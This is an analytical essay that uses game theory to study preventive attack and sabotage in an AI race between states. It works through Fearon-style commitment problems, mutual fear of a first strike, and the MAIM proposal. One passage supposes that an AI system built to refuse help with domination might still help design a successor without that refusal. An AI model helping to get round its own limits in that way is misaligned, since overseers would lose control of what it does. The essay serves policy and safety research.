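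In their models, chance first determines whether the builder is restrained or aggressive. The builder knows its type, but the threatener knows only the odds of each type. The builder then chooses a signal of size m. For example, it might make a public promise and lose m if it breaks that promise. The threatener sees the signal and either starts a preventive war, which ends the game, or waits. If it waits, the builder gains a decisive lead and chooses whether to dominate the threatener or hold back.

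Let G be an aggressive builder's gain from domination, H the threatener's loss from it, and F each state's loss from a preventive war. The table uses invented values of 50 for G, 60 for H and 20 for F. It covers the case of tied hands, in which the builder loses m only if it breaks its promise.

| How the game ends | Restrained builder | Aggressive builder | Threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatener attacks | −20 | −20 | −20 |
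| Threatener waits, builder dominates | −m | 50 − m | −60 |
| Threatener waits, builder holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A restrained builder gains nothing from domination, so any penalty holds it back. If m is 30, an aggressive builder breaks its promise and still comes out 20 ahead. If m is at least 50, it does no better by dominating than by holding back, and the threatener can safely wait. Both types can therefore show restraint only if

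m ≥ G.

The promise does not reveal the builder's type. If only restrained builders made it and the threatener trusted them, an aggressive builder would make it too, because doing so would avoid a war worth −20 to it, and it could always hold back later and get 0. Raising the penalty for breaking the promise does not change this, since a builder that keeps its word never incurs the penalty. A large enough penalty works by changing what an aggressive builder does, so the threatener no longer needs to know which type it faces.

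Patell and Guest can separate the types only by assuming that an aggressive builder expects a loss, u, from leaving its lead unused, because its rival could catch up. The types can then behave differently if u ≥ F and m ≥ G + F. With u at 25 and m at 75, an aggressive builder that promised restraint would end up with −25 whether it kept the promise or broke it. It would rather refuse to promise and fight at once, which gives it −20. A restrained builder promises and avoids war.

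This is a strong assumption, since few governments would prefer an immediate war to an unused lead. A milder fear only makes restraint harder to secure. With u at 10, an aggressive builder would still make the promise, but enforcing it would take a penalty of 60 instead of 50.

### Why spending alone proves nothing

Suppose the builder instead spends m at the start and never gets it back. A restrained builder would spend up to 20 to avoid a war. An aggressive one would spend up to 70, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate, so it would match any sum a restrained builder would spend. The spending also doesn't affect the builder's last choice, because domination is still worth 50 more to an aggressive builder than holding back. If the builder also fears leaving its lead unused, domination becomes even more attractive.

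Patell and Guest get the same result for installment costs, which the builder bears later whatever it does with its lead. Reducible costs, which the builder bears at the start but recovers by holding back, work much like tying its hands.

| Type of cost | When the builder loses m | Can it restrain both types? | Can it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it dominates | Yes, if m ≥ G | Only with the added fear |
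| Sunk | At the start, in every case | No | No |
| Installment | Later, unless war comes first | No | No |
| Reducible | At the start, with a refund for holding back | Yes, if m ≥ G | Only with the added fear |

A deposit held by a third country would be a reducible cost. The United States could house many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. Unlike audience costs, this penalty would not depend on anyone's disapproval. But an aggressive builder might recover the chips by force. In the model, the builder also loses its deposit if the threatener attacks anyway, so a restrained builder that deposited 50 would end up with −70 instead of −20.

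### When power and intentions change

A promise about a decisive lead has to hold after the builder has become much more powerful. If AI made the United States so rich that a given loss hurt only a quarter as much, the country would have to deposit 200 today for forfeiting it later to hurt as much as losing 50 does now. Audience costs might shrink too. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other states would have little leverage over a country that no longer needed them.

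Intentions can also change, as Libya discovered. Suppose the threatener is convinced that the builder is restrained today, but sees a probability z that it will have turned aggressive by the time it has its lead. If an aggressive builder would dominate, the threatener loses zH on average by waiting and F by fighting, so it waits only when

z ≤ F / H.

In the example, it attacks if it sees more than a one-in-three chance of such a change. Patell and Guest say this can undermine a tied-hands promise that both types had converged on, but it can do so only if the new leaders would gain more from domination than they would lose from the penalty. A larger penalty would restrain them too.

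More ambitiously, a builder could try to make domination impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Developers cannot yet make such refusals reliable. The United States would also have to prove that it had no secret systems without this limit. And a system that refused to dominate anyone might still help design a successor that would not refuse.

### An uncertain adversary

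Patell and Guest are more hopeful that a promise can work on a rival that is unsure what is coming. Such a rival may doubt that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one for domination. Suppose the rival gives each of these an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, and would lose 60 from domination and 20 from war. The chance of domination is then 51% and the expected loss about 31, so the rival prefers war. If an American promise lowered only the last probability, from 80% to 50%, the expected loss would fall to 19.2 and the rival would wait, even though it still saw an even chance that the United States would use a decisive lead for domination.

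A lead that rivals expect to be temporary also makes the promise easier, because it has to hold only until they catch up.

The less a rival would lose by attacking, the more reassurance it needs. If a war would leave it 20 worse off, it would fight only if the chance of domination exceeded one in three. If covert sabotage could stop the project just as surely and leave it only 5 worse off, it would attack at any chance above about 8%, so a promise just credible enough to prevent war would not prevent sabotage.

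## How deterrence turns into early attack

A threatener may attack early because of a false alarm, but it may also attack when its intelligence is accurate and the builder has crossed no line. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division would always leave both better off than fighting. They may still fight if one of them could not be trusted to respect that division later.

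### A large and sudden shift in power

James Fearon set out the basic argument in 1995. Suppose the builder and the threatener divide something worth 1 each year, and each year counts for 0.9 times as much as the year before, so the whole future is worth 10. Either state can start a war, which destroys a fifth of the total and gives the winner the rest. The builder has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 70% chance next year, when its new technology will be ready.

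If the threatener fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6. If it waits, the builder can concede at most this year's entire benefit, which is worth 1. From next year on, the builder could get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year by fighting and will not accept less, so the threatener gets at most 0.44 a year, worth 9 × 0.44 = 3.96 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 4.96, which is less than 5.6, so the threatener attacks.

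The builder gets only 2.4 from this war. It would rather settle for 4 and leave the threatener 6, but to honor that bargain it would have to accept about 0.44 a year when it could get 0.56 by fighting. The threatener knows this. By waiting, it gives up 3.44 of what it could expect to win by force. The builder can make up for only 2.8 of that, which is this year's 1 plus the 1.8 saved by avoiding a later war.

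When both states are very patient, one year's concession hardly counts. Let Δ be the rise in the builder's chance of winning and w the share that war destroys. Bargaining then fails when

Δ(1 − w) > w.

If war destroys 20%, a sudden rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough to prompt an early attack. The speed of the rise matters as much as its size. If the builder's chance of winning rose from 30% to 70% in four yearly steps, the builder could concede everything for four years instead of one. Waiting would then be worth about 6.3 to the threatener, so it would not attack.

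The builder could also limit how strong it becomes. If it could bind itself to a 60% chance of winning, waiting would be worth 5.68 and the threatener would hold back. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states do not always reassure their rivals this way, and cites demilitarized zones as an example of states limiting their own ability to attack. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the same reasoning to conflict between AI systems and people, and proposes capping increases in AI capabilities.

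Sometimes a concession shifts power, as when a state gives up high ground. Fearon found that the weaker side keeps conceding without a fight as long as each concession shifts the balance only slightly. Powell shows that war becomes certain only if a concession makes the balance jump by at least w / (1 − w), or 25 points in the example. A threatener that tolerates salami tactics, in which a rival gains through many small steps, may therefore still attack over a single step that causes a large, sudden shift.

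Better intelligence would not prevent such a war. Powell points out that Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims in 1939, and that this made war more likely. "I don't see any way of accommodating him," the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote a few days before the war began.

A shift of power inside a country can have the same effect. Suppose a state has a 90% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the total, so its rival would concede up to 92% of the total to avoid the war. The state's ruling faction takes 80% of whatever the state gets if it stays in power and 20% if it does not. It has a 50% chance of staying in power after a settlement and an 80% chance after a victory. The faction expects 46% of the total from the settlement and 49% from the war, so it prefers war, although the country as a whole would do better to settle.

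### Testing the argument in a laboratory

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley tested Fearon's model on paid volunteers in 2009. They played in anonymous pairs. In each round, one player proposed how to divide a resource worth 1, and the other accepted or rejected the offer. A rejection cost each player 0.2 and started a lottery, whose winner kept the whole resource in every remaining round. The proposer's chance of winning the lottery was 30% in the first round and 70% afterwards.

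A computer decided after each round whether the pair would continue. For one group of 36 people the chance of continuing was 30%, and for another group of 36 it was 70%. In theory, a responder in the first group should accept an opening offer of about 0.73. A responder in the second group should reject even an offer of the whole resource, because later rounds are likely and a stronger proposer would exploit them. Everyone played the experiment twice.

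| Opening offers rejected | 30% chance of continuing | 70% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| First time through, all offers | 55% | 54% |
| First time through, offers of 0.7 or more | 24% | 43% |
| Second time through, all offers | 51% | 63% |
| Second time through, offers of 0.7 or more | 35% | 61% |

A longer future made people fight more, whereas studies usually find that repeated dealings encourage cooperation. The evidence is strongest for generous offers. For all offers together, the 12-point difference on the second attempt could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). The players' behavior was also far from the theory's exact predictions. Players who the theory predicted would reject every offer accepted 37% of them, and proposers in the other group offered 0.63 on average instead of 0.73. A later pair of experiments, *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems*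 (2017), measured emotional arousal through the skin and again found that people reject offers when they expect the other side to grow stronger. Both studies suggest that people notice the problem without having the theory explained to them, though neither shows how a cabinet would behave.

### When each fears the other will strike first

Now suppose both states are building and each can sabotage the other. The table gives one state's payoffs, and its rival's are the same.

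| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 10 | 0 |
| State attacks | 8 | 3 |

A state that is sure its rival will wait does best to wait, and a state that is sure its rival will attack does best to attack. Peace and war are both equilibria. Let A be what a state loses by attacking a rival that would have waited, here 10 − 8 = 2. Let B be what it loses by waiting for a rival that attacks, here 3 − 0 = 3. Attacking becomes the better choice once the chance that the rival will attack exceeds

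A / (A + B),

which is 40% in the example.

Even a much smaller chance of attack can grow. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied whether two rational players' fear of each other's fear could multiply a slight initial probability of attack. Suppose each government's A is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.2 and 3.8, and each government knows only its own figure. The 5% with a negative A would attack even a peaceful rival. Governments with an A just above zero know this and would attack too, out of caution, which brings the total to 9%. Others have to allow for that 9%, so the total keeps rising, to 12%, 16%, 19%, 22%, 27%, 32%, 41%, 57% and finally 100%. If B were 1 instead of 3, the total would stop rising at about 7%.

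Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, show that very slight uncertainty can be enough to rule out peace. In their model two groups decide again and again whether to attack, and each has a private and almost exact estimate of what peace is worth. Each attacks if its estimate falls below some cut-off. A group whose estimate is right at the cut-off has to reckon with about an even chance that the other's estimate is lower, and therefore that the other will attack. Peace lasts only if waiting is still the better choice at even odds, which between equal rivals means

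A > B.

The example fails this test, because A is 2 and B is 3. If both groups knew exactly what peace was worth, peace could last whenever A was positive, and B would not matter. With slight uncertainty, a state's payoff from being struck first also affects whether anyone strikes. If backup sites raised that payoff from 0 to 2, B would fall to 1 and peace could last.

More destructive weapons can therefore either support peace or undermine it. Suppose that, starting from this safer position, new sabotage tools lower the payoff for striking first from 8 to 7, for attacking simultaneously from 3 to 2, and for being struck first from 2 to −2. Attacking a peaceful rival is now less attractive, since A has risen from 2 to 3. But B has risen from 1 to 4, so peace no longer lasts. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that extremely destructive weapons tend to deter because striking first gains little,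 while weapons of intermediate power may cause war.

An unequal balance can sometimes be safer than an equal one. Peace lasts between unequal rivals if the product of their As exceeds the product of their Bs. Suppose the stronger state has an A of 1 and a B of 0.5, since it has little to fear from the other's first strike. The weaker state has an A of 6 and a B of 1. The products are 6 and 0.5, so peace lasts. The weaker state still needs enough force to keep the stronger one's A above zero.

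When the harm from being struck first would otherwise keep growing, an outside power can also help prevent war by promising to step in and end the fighting, even if it would arrive late. If both sides were certain about everything, the same promise would only make war less harmful and therefore more tempting.

If the advantage of striking first is large enough, war can start even when neither side fears an attack. Suppose two states are evenly matched, but whichever strikes first has a 65% chance of winning, and war destroys 20% of a total worth 1, leaving 0.8 for the winner. Striking first is then worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 to each state, and no division of the total can give both of them that much. Powell treats this as another sudden shift of power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first.

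The possibility that a third party will intervene can change whether striking first is the better choice. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) considers an agent that has found another and doesn't know whether anyone else is nearby. In one example the other agent is a known aggressor, and striking it gives the first agent 2.63 expected periods of survival, compared with 1.91 for doing nothing. Striking is guaranteed to remain better only if the chance that an unseen agent will intervene is at most 44.5%. Above that, the better choice depends on whom the newcomer would help. A state considering sabotage usually knows who the other states are, but it may know little about how they would respond.

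### When the window is closing

Waiting for the builder to visibly cross the line is safe only while a later attack would work about as well as one today. The builder may be burying or dispersing its facilities, or it may be close to finishing a weapon that would make any attack too dangerous. The threatener's ability to attack may also weaken. For example, a cyberattack with a 70% chance of success today will have about a 20% chance in a year if it depends on a flaw that the builder has a 10% chance of fixing each month.

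Suppose the builder has stopped below the line, and let y be the chance that it will later cross in plain view. The threatener can attack now, with probability p of success, or wait and attack only if the builder crosses, when the probability will have fallen to p′. As before, an attack costs it k and the finished technology would cost it L. It can attack only once. Attacking now leaves it with an expected loss of k + (1 − p)yL. Waiting leaves it with y[k + (1 − p′)L], as long as an attack would still be worthwhile later. Attacking now is better when

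p − p′ > k(1 − y) / (yL).

With p at 0.7, k at 30, L at 80 and y at 60%, attacking now means an expected loss of 44.4.

| Chance that a later attack works | Expected loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 32.4 | Wait |
| 60% | 37.2 | Wait |
| 50% | 42.0 | Wait |
| 40% | 46.8 | Attack now |
| 30% | 48.0 | Attack now |

In the last row, a later attack would no longer be worth launching, so the threatener would have to accept the crossing whether or not it saw it happen.

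In this example, the builder has only protected itself, and it may never have intended to cross. But if y is below about 54%, an early attack is not worthwhile however quickly the window closes, because the danger it would remove is too small. A builder is therefore safer if it hardens its facilities early, while its program is still far from the line. If it waits until its rivals expect a crossing, the start of construction may prompt them to attack.

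Openness can have a similar effect late in a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that good monitoring calms an AI race as long as it shows that the rival is years from success. Once monitoring shows that the rival is about to win, the trailing state may rush out an unsafe system. The same news could also lead the trailing state to sabotage the leader.

### When both would share the catastrophe

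In the AI race modelled by *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a larger shared disaster does not make states more careful, because the expected loss from it is the same whether a state leads or follows. The leader expects π × prize − (1 − π)D − I, where π is the chance of keeping control, D is each state's loss in a disaster and I is the cost of deploying. The follower expects −(1 − π)D, so leading is better whenever the prize exceeds I / π.

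A world in which nobody deploys is worth 0 to both. Deploying is better than that only if the prize exceeds

[I + (1 − π)D] / π.

The paper's threshold for a nuclear first strike has the same form, because a nuclear power that waits stays safe. But the paper assumes that a state that waits in the AI race will still suffer from its rival's disaster.

If I is 5, π is one half and D is 100, the two thresholds are 10 and 110. At a prize of 50, the leader's expected payoff is −30 and the follower's is −50. Each state would therefore rather deploy than let the other do so, although both would prefer that neither did. The paper calls the range of prizes between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Raising D to 1,000 moves the upper threshold to 1,010.

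The result depends on what a state gains by waiting. In the paper's formula, π rises with time spent on safety research, but the comparison of leader and follower holds π fixed and assumes the rival will deploy. Suppose instead that a year of research raises π from 50% to 75%. A state that deploys now is sure to be first. If it waits, its rival may deploy during the year at the lower level of safety. If the rival also waits, each has an even chance of being first at the end of the year. With a prize of 50, waiting is best if the rival is sufficiently unlikely to deploy during the year.

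| Loss in a disaster, D | Waiting is best if the rival's chance of deploying is below |
|---|---|
| 20 | 6% |
| 100 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 92% |

In the amended example, a greater disaster makes waiting more attractive. D cancels out only if the rival is certain to go ahead or if nobody learns anything about safety in the extra year. The paper defends the first assumption by saying that the race is already under way, but in a RAND model of the choice before a race begins, fear of disaster can deter both sides from racing. The paper also relies on the assumption that the rival will go ahead when it predicts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would not slow the race. In the amended example, a warning shot would help if each state thought the other had also taken it seriously.

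In the paper, a state also cannot stop its rival. Suppose the state that expects to lose can sabotage the leader's project, and would not deploy its own afterward. Sabotage lowers its payoff by 10 and has a 70% chance of ending the leader's project. Its expected payoff is then −10 − 0.3 × 50 = −25, compared with −30 from deploying first. Sabotage is the better choice once D exceeds about 86. Shared danger can therefore give each side a reason to attack the other's project, even where it cannot stop a race.

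A state is more willing to deploy first if it believes it is more likely than its rival to keep control. Suppose it puts its own chance at 60% and its rival's at 50%. Deploying first then seems to reduce the expected loss from disaster by 10, which exceeds the cost of 5, so the state would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing.

The paper proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is to make a developer deposit money that it forfeits if it deploys a system without an independent safety certificate. In the model, the deposit would have to be 2D, twice the loss from global ruin, to give each state the right incentive, and the paper acknowledges that nobody could post that much. The second is to share the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 48% of it. That brings back Fearon's problem, because a winner strong enough to dominate its rival would have to keep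 sharing the prize.

Some remedies also work against each other. Backup sites calm mutual fear, for example, but building them can close a rival's window for sabotage.

| Route to early attack | Condition | Warning signs | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden shift in power | The threatener's coming loss exceeds what the builder can concede now plus what peace saves | A breakthrough expected soon, and no limit on how the builder may use it | Slower or shared gains, and a limit on the builder's future strength that others can check |
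| Mutual fear | The chance that the rival attacks exceeds A / (A + B) | Exposed projects on both sides, and preparations for a disabling first strike | Backups that make a first strike less damaging, and guarantees from outside powers |
| Closing window | The attack's chance of success is falling fast and a crossing is likely | New bunkers or dispersal late in a program, or lost access to the builder's networks | Hardening early, and inspections that make a later crossing less likely |
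| Shared catastrophe | Each state expects the other to deploy whatever it does | Shortened safety tests, and each side's belief that only its own system is safe | Pauses that rivals can verify, forfeitable deposits and a shared prize |

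## Mutual assured AI malfunction: the proposal and its models

Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, relies on the expectation of an early attack to keep the peace, whereas in the games above an early attack usually meant that deterrence had failed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed it in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, along with measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to keep the United States competitive. They start from the claim that a rival's superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field, would threaten a state's survival. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it, in which case it could destroy everyone. They conclude that states will disable such a project before it succeeds, so a government that foresees this has reason not to start one.

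### The ladder and its upkeep

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as the default, a standoff that states were already approaching without a treaty. TIME's op-ed *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* makes the same case more cautiously, expecting MAIM to become the default as nations recognize the possibility.

The proposed responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage of training runs, then to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. This last step is punishment, while the sabotage before it is mainly denial. In MIRI's view, the milder steps give the builder a chance to back down and let the threatening state find out whether small attacks are enough before it tries larger ones.

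*Superintelligence Strategy* contains no formal model, so it doesn't specify which payoffs would make the standoff stable. It does recommend ways to maintain the standoff, each of which changes some part of the sabotage game.

| Measure | Main effect | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Make the rungs of the ladder clear in advance | The builder is surer that an attack would come | Leaders may have to attack when they would rather not |
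| Put data centers far from cities | Lower k, because an attack kills fewer people | A weaker promise to spare a builder that stops |
| Avoid hardening AI projects | Higher p | A weaker promise to spare a builder that stops |
| Open projects to inspection | Lower r | Possibly higher p, because inspectors learn the layout |
| Set up joint off-switches | p close to 1 | Very low k, unless using a switch also harms the user |

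Several of these measures make the threat more credible but weaken the assurance that a builder that stops will not be attacked. In the original example, attacking a builder that had stopped would avert an expected loss of 16.8 but cause the threatener a loss of 30. If moving data centers away from cities reduced the second loss to 16, the threatener would gain slightly by attacking a compliant builder.

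The off-switch raises the same problem more sharply. Suppose a switch always works and using it lowers the threatener's payoff by only 2, so k is 2. With L at 80, the threatener would use the switch even on a builder that had stopped, unless it put the chance of a secret crossing at 2.5% or less. If the switch also shut down the threatener's own AI project, worth 30 to it, k would be 32 and the threatener would tolerate a chance of up to 40%. The threat would still be credible, because L would still exceed k. A switch that stops everyone is therefore safer than one that lets each state stop the other.

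### Sabotage as a Prisoner's Dilemma

Root's RAND paper comes closest to a formal test of a world in which AI powers sabotage each other. In its one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation would produce the highest economic growth, but each state sabotages the other. The payoffs below are invented but have this structure.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| State cooperates | 4 | 0 |
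| State sabotages | 5 | 2 |

Sabotage is better whatever the rival does, so each state ends up with a payoff of 2 instead of 4. Root then extends the game with repeated play, preemptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AI might bring. Each addition makes the competition worse.

The threat of later punishment may not restrain a state that could win before the punishment starts, which is surprising because repetition usually makes cooperation easier. Suppose cooperation is worth 4 a year and each year counts for 0.8 times as much as the year before, so lasting cooperation is worth 20. A state that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 5 in the first year and 2 in each later year, when the rival sabotages it in return. Its total is 13, so it cooperates. Now suppose a year of unanswered sabotage also brings a 20% chance of a decisive weapon, which ends the contest and is worth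 60. Sabotage is then worth 23.4, with 5 from the first year, 12 from the chance of the weapon and 6.4 from the later years if the weapon doesn't arrive. This is more than 20, so cooperation breaks down.

Root finally adds risks that build up over time and fall on both states, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology to others, which could make cooperation on nonproliferation possible. Suppose that in the one-shot game, a state that sabotages its rival also rushes its own program, adding one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would reduce each state's payoff by D. Once D exceeds 100, a state that expects its rival to cooperate does best to cooperate too, and once D exceeds 200, it does best to cooperate whatever its rival does. Between 100 and 200, each state cooperates only if it trusts the other to do so. Unlike in the race to deploy first, the disaster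 does not cancel out, because each state can reduce the danger by its own restraint.

The one-shot game is a poor test of MAIM's threat. Under MAIM, a state is supposed to sabotage only a rival that makes a bid for dominance. In the one-shot game, both states move at the same time, so neither can make its sabotage depend on what the other does. The game predicts constant mutual harassment, and tabletop exercises provide a little evidence for that. In two of them, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, MIRI often saw the American and Chinese players covertly sabotage each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small.

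### Does the threat have an equilibrium at all?

A stronger objection is that MAIM cannot have a stable equilibrium. In the model behind this objection, each state can cooperate, race for superintelligence or attack its rival's project, and the winner of the race may receive an infinite prize. Any chance of such a prize outweighs any finite loss, so racing is always better than cooperating.

The conclusion follows, but only because the prize is infinite. A builder with that payoff would race even if attacks worked 99.99% of the time and did a million in damage. By the same reasoning, nuclear deterrence would fail whenever a first strike had the slightest chance of winning an infinite prize. With a finite prize, the deterrence condition from the sabotage game sets a limit. The builder stops when

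V < (d + c) / (1 − p),

which is about 117 in the original example and 700 if the attack is 95% reliable. The objection is right that a bigger prize makes deterrence harder, but it doesn't show that deterrence is impossible.

It is also wrong about equilibrium in general. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finite payoffs and finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if the players may choose their moves at random. The important question is whether an equilibrium is peaceful, and the sabotage game has a peaceful one whenever its conditions for credibility, deterrence and assurance all hold.

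*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives another reason to doubt that racing is always the best strategy. It starts with a nuclear standoff in which both states get 0 if neither strikes. A state that strikes a peaceful rival suffers retaliation and gets −2. If both strike, each gets −4, and a state that waits while the other strikes gets −5. The post argues that, under plausible assumptions, the AI race has the same structure, so each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other.

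That peace would survive some mutual fear. A state loses 2 by striking a peaceful rival and 1 by holding back against an aggressive one, so it should strike only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so. Because the first loss is larger, peace would also survive slight uncertainty about the payoffs. A comment on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* proposes a bleaker game, in which any strike ruins both sides equally. Restraint is never worse than striking in this game, but a state that is sure its rival will strike gains nothing by holding back.

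### A pause without sabotage

If states fear losing control of AI enough, they may stop racing without being threatened. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this possibility. Two states each choose once between racing and pausing, and neither can sabotage the other. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. A state that pauses and still wins does not face this risk.

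A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of C for each state. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. For two equally capable states, with W at 1 and C at 5, the model's formulas give the following payoffs.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| State races | 0.08 | −0.33 |

A state that races against a paused rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. But a win would then be worth only 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 on average, so the state does better to pause. If its rival races, the state does better to race too. It is therefore an equilibrium for both states to pause, and also for both to race.

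Let P be a state's chance of winning if both states do the same thing, s the probability that a race winner keeps control, and σ the amount of uncertainty about who will win. The speed advantage from racing depends on B = (1 − s) / σ. A state that expects its rival to pause will also pause when

C ≥ W(1 − e^−B)(1 − P) / (1 − s) − 1.

A state that expects its rival to race will pause only when

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P) / (1 − s) − 1.

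The table applies these conditions with s = 0.85. The capability gap is the leader's advantage. A gap of 0.1 gives the leader a 73% chance of winning if both states do the same thing.

| Situation | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | Either, depending on trust | C above 8.9 |
| No gap, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C below 0.8 | Either, depending on trust | C above 2.2 |
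| No gap, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C below 0.8 | Either, depending on trust | C above 5.9 |
| Gap of 0.1, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 2.8 | Either, depending on trust | C above 4.3 |
| Gap of 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.4 | Leader pauses, laggard races | C above 3.6 |

The last row includes an outcome that would be dangerous by MAIM's own reasoning, in which the leader is confident enough to pause and the laggard uses the pause to catch up. Where the outcome depends on trust, the test for slight uncertainty narrows the range. In the first row, a mutual pause passes that test once C exceeds about 2.9.

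The model makes a moratorium easier to sustain by assuming that a "pause" does not end the race, because one state still wins later, in perfect safety. If a pause instead meant that nobody built superintelligence, and both states valued this at 0, a state facing a paused rival would race unless C exceeded 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7, rather than 1.6. In the formulas, somebody always wins and σ affects only who, although Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

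Each state also chooses only once, so it cannot respond if the other cheats. For two equal states with C at 1, the model predicts a race because racing against a paused rival yields 0.57, while pausing with it yields 0.50. If the rival could see the race begin and join at once, racing would yield only 0.28, so a pause would hold.

Sabotage would do less to protect the pause in this example. If it worked 70% of the time and only forced the racing state back to a pause, that state could expect about 0.52, slightly more than if it had never raced. The responding state would get about 0.06 by staying paused, 0.28 by joining the race and 0.37 − k by sabotaging. It would choose sabotage only if k were below about 0.09, or 9% of the value of a safe win. A state that can respond by racing therefore needs a lower k to choose sabotage than a state that can't.

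Roussel and colleagues think that perceptions of C are rising. Their evidence includes a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and a declaration on AI's catastrophic risks that 28 countries agreed to the same year. Both show concern, but neither shows that a government thinks losing control would be several times as bad as winning would be good. MAIM requires less of governments, because a state need only fear what its rival would do with superintelligence. Other modelers have put more weight on beliefs and timing. A second RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), accounts for the returns a state earns before it reaches its goal and for what states believe about costs and timelines.

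### Would a state carry out the threat?

The sharpest disagreement about MAIM concerns k, the cost of attacking. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney consider a case in which the United States leads in AI and China threatens to sabotage its projects. They point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and that a missile strike on a data center would be even more provocative. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could encourage that choice by threatening massive retaliation, hardening its projects and hiding how far they have advanced.

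Wildeford and Delaney also list features of nuclear deterrence that MAIM lacks or may lack, including clear attribution and weapons that survive a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM depends on neither, because states sabotage a dangerous project instead of retaliating for an attack. They are right about credibility, since untraceable sabotage has a lower k, but a lower k also weakens assurance.

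Hendrycks and Khoja respond to concerns about escalation by arguing that a bid for total dominance is itself the aggressive act. They expect norms to change once governments understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks. They also compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. That comparison is weak evidence about k between the United States and China, because Iran has no nuclear weapons to respond with.

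A threatener must believe that L is large, not just that a loss is possible. Suppose China's leaders would lose 400 if the United States dominated them, but think an American superintelligence has only a 20% chance of leading to domination. L is then 80, and an attack that works 70% of the time averts an expected loss of 56, well above the original cost of 30. If they put the chance at 5%, L is 20, and the attack averts an expected loss of only 14, which is less than the cost. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments would be confident enough to act, partly because China was only about six months behind when they wrote. In a comment under their essay, a reader who is apparently one of the proposal's authors replies that a gap of a few months could become a large gap in power if AI began improving itself quickly. The commenter also counts stealing a rival's model as sabotage, since theft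 narrows the gap.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take a position between the two camps. They argue that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over an apparently harmless activity. Yet either might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban Missile Crisis, if it could see its rival's leading AIs rapidly improving themselves. On this view, the threat becomes credible only very late, when the builder may have nearly finished.

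The two sides also disagree about p, partly because they have different targets in mind. Michael Mazarr, the RAND political scientist who wrote *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja want to disable the leading project, which relies on a few enormous data centers, poorly guarded information and fragile chip supplies. An attack on a few sites could seriously delay that project while leaving most of the country's AI industry intact. Whether the delay would be enough depends on how quickly the rest of the industry could take over the work.

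### Would the threat be enough?

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller raised a different problem in 2025, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A builder loses its program whether it obeys the threat or suffers an attack, so it may lose nothing by trying to build. In the sabotage game, c and d are then both 0, and the deterrence condition becomes (1 − p)V < 0, which can't hold however reliable the attack is.

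Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined builder would have more to lose than its program. Rivals would respond with increasingly severe measures, and the builder would have to spend heavily on protecting itself even if no one attacked. In the example, c and d would then be well above 0. A builder that continued anyway would also reveal its hostile intentions, making harsher action easier to justify. They add that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence, by slowing states down or steering them away from the most dangerous methods.

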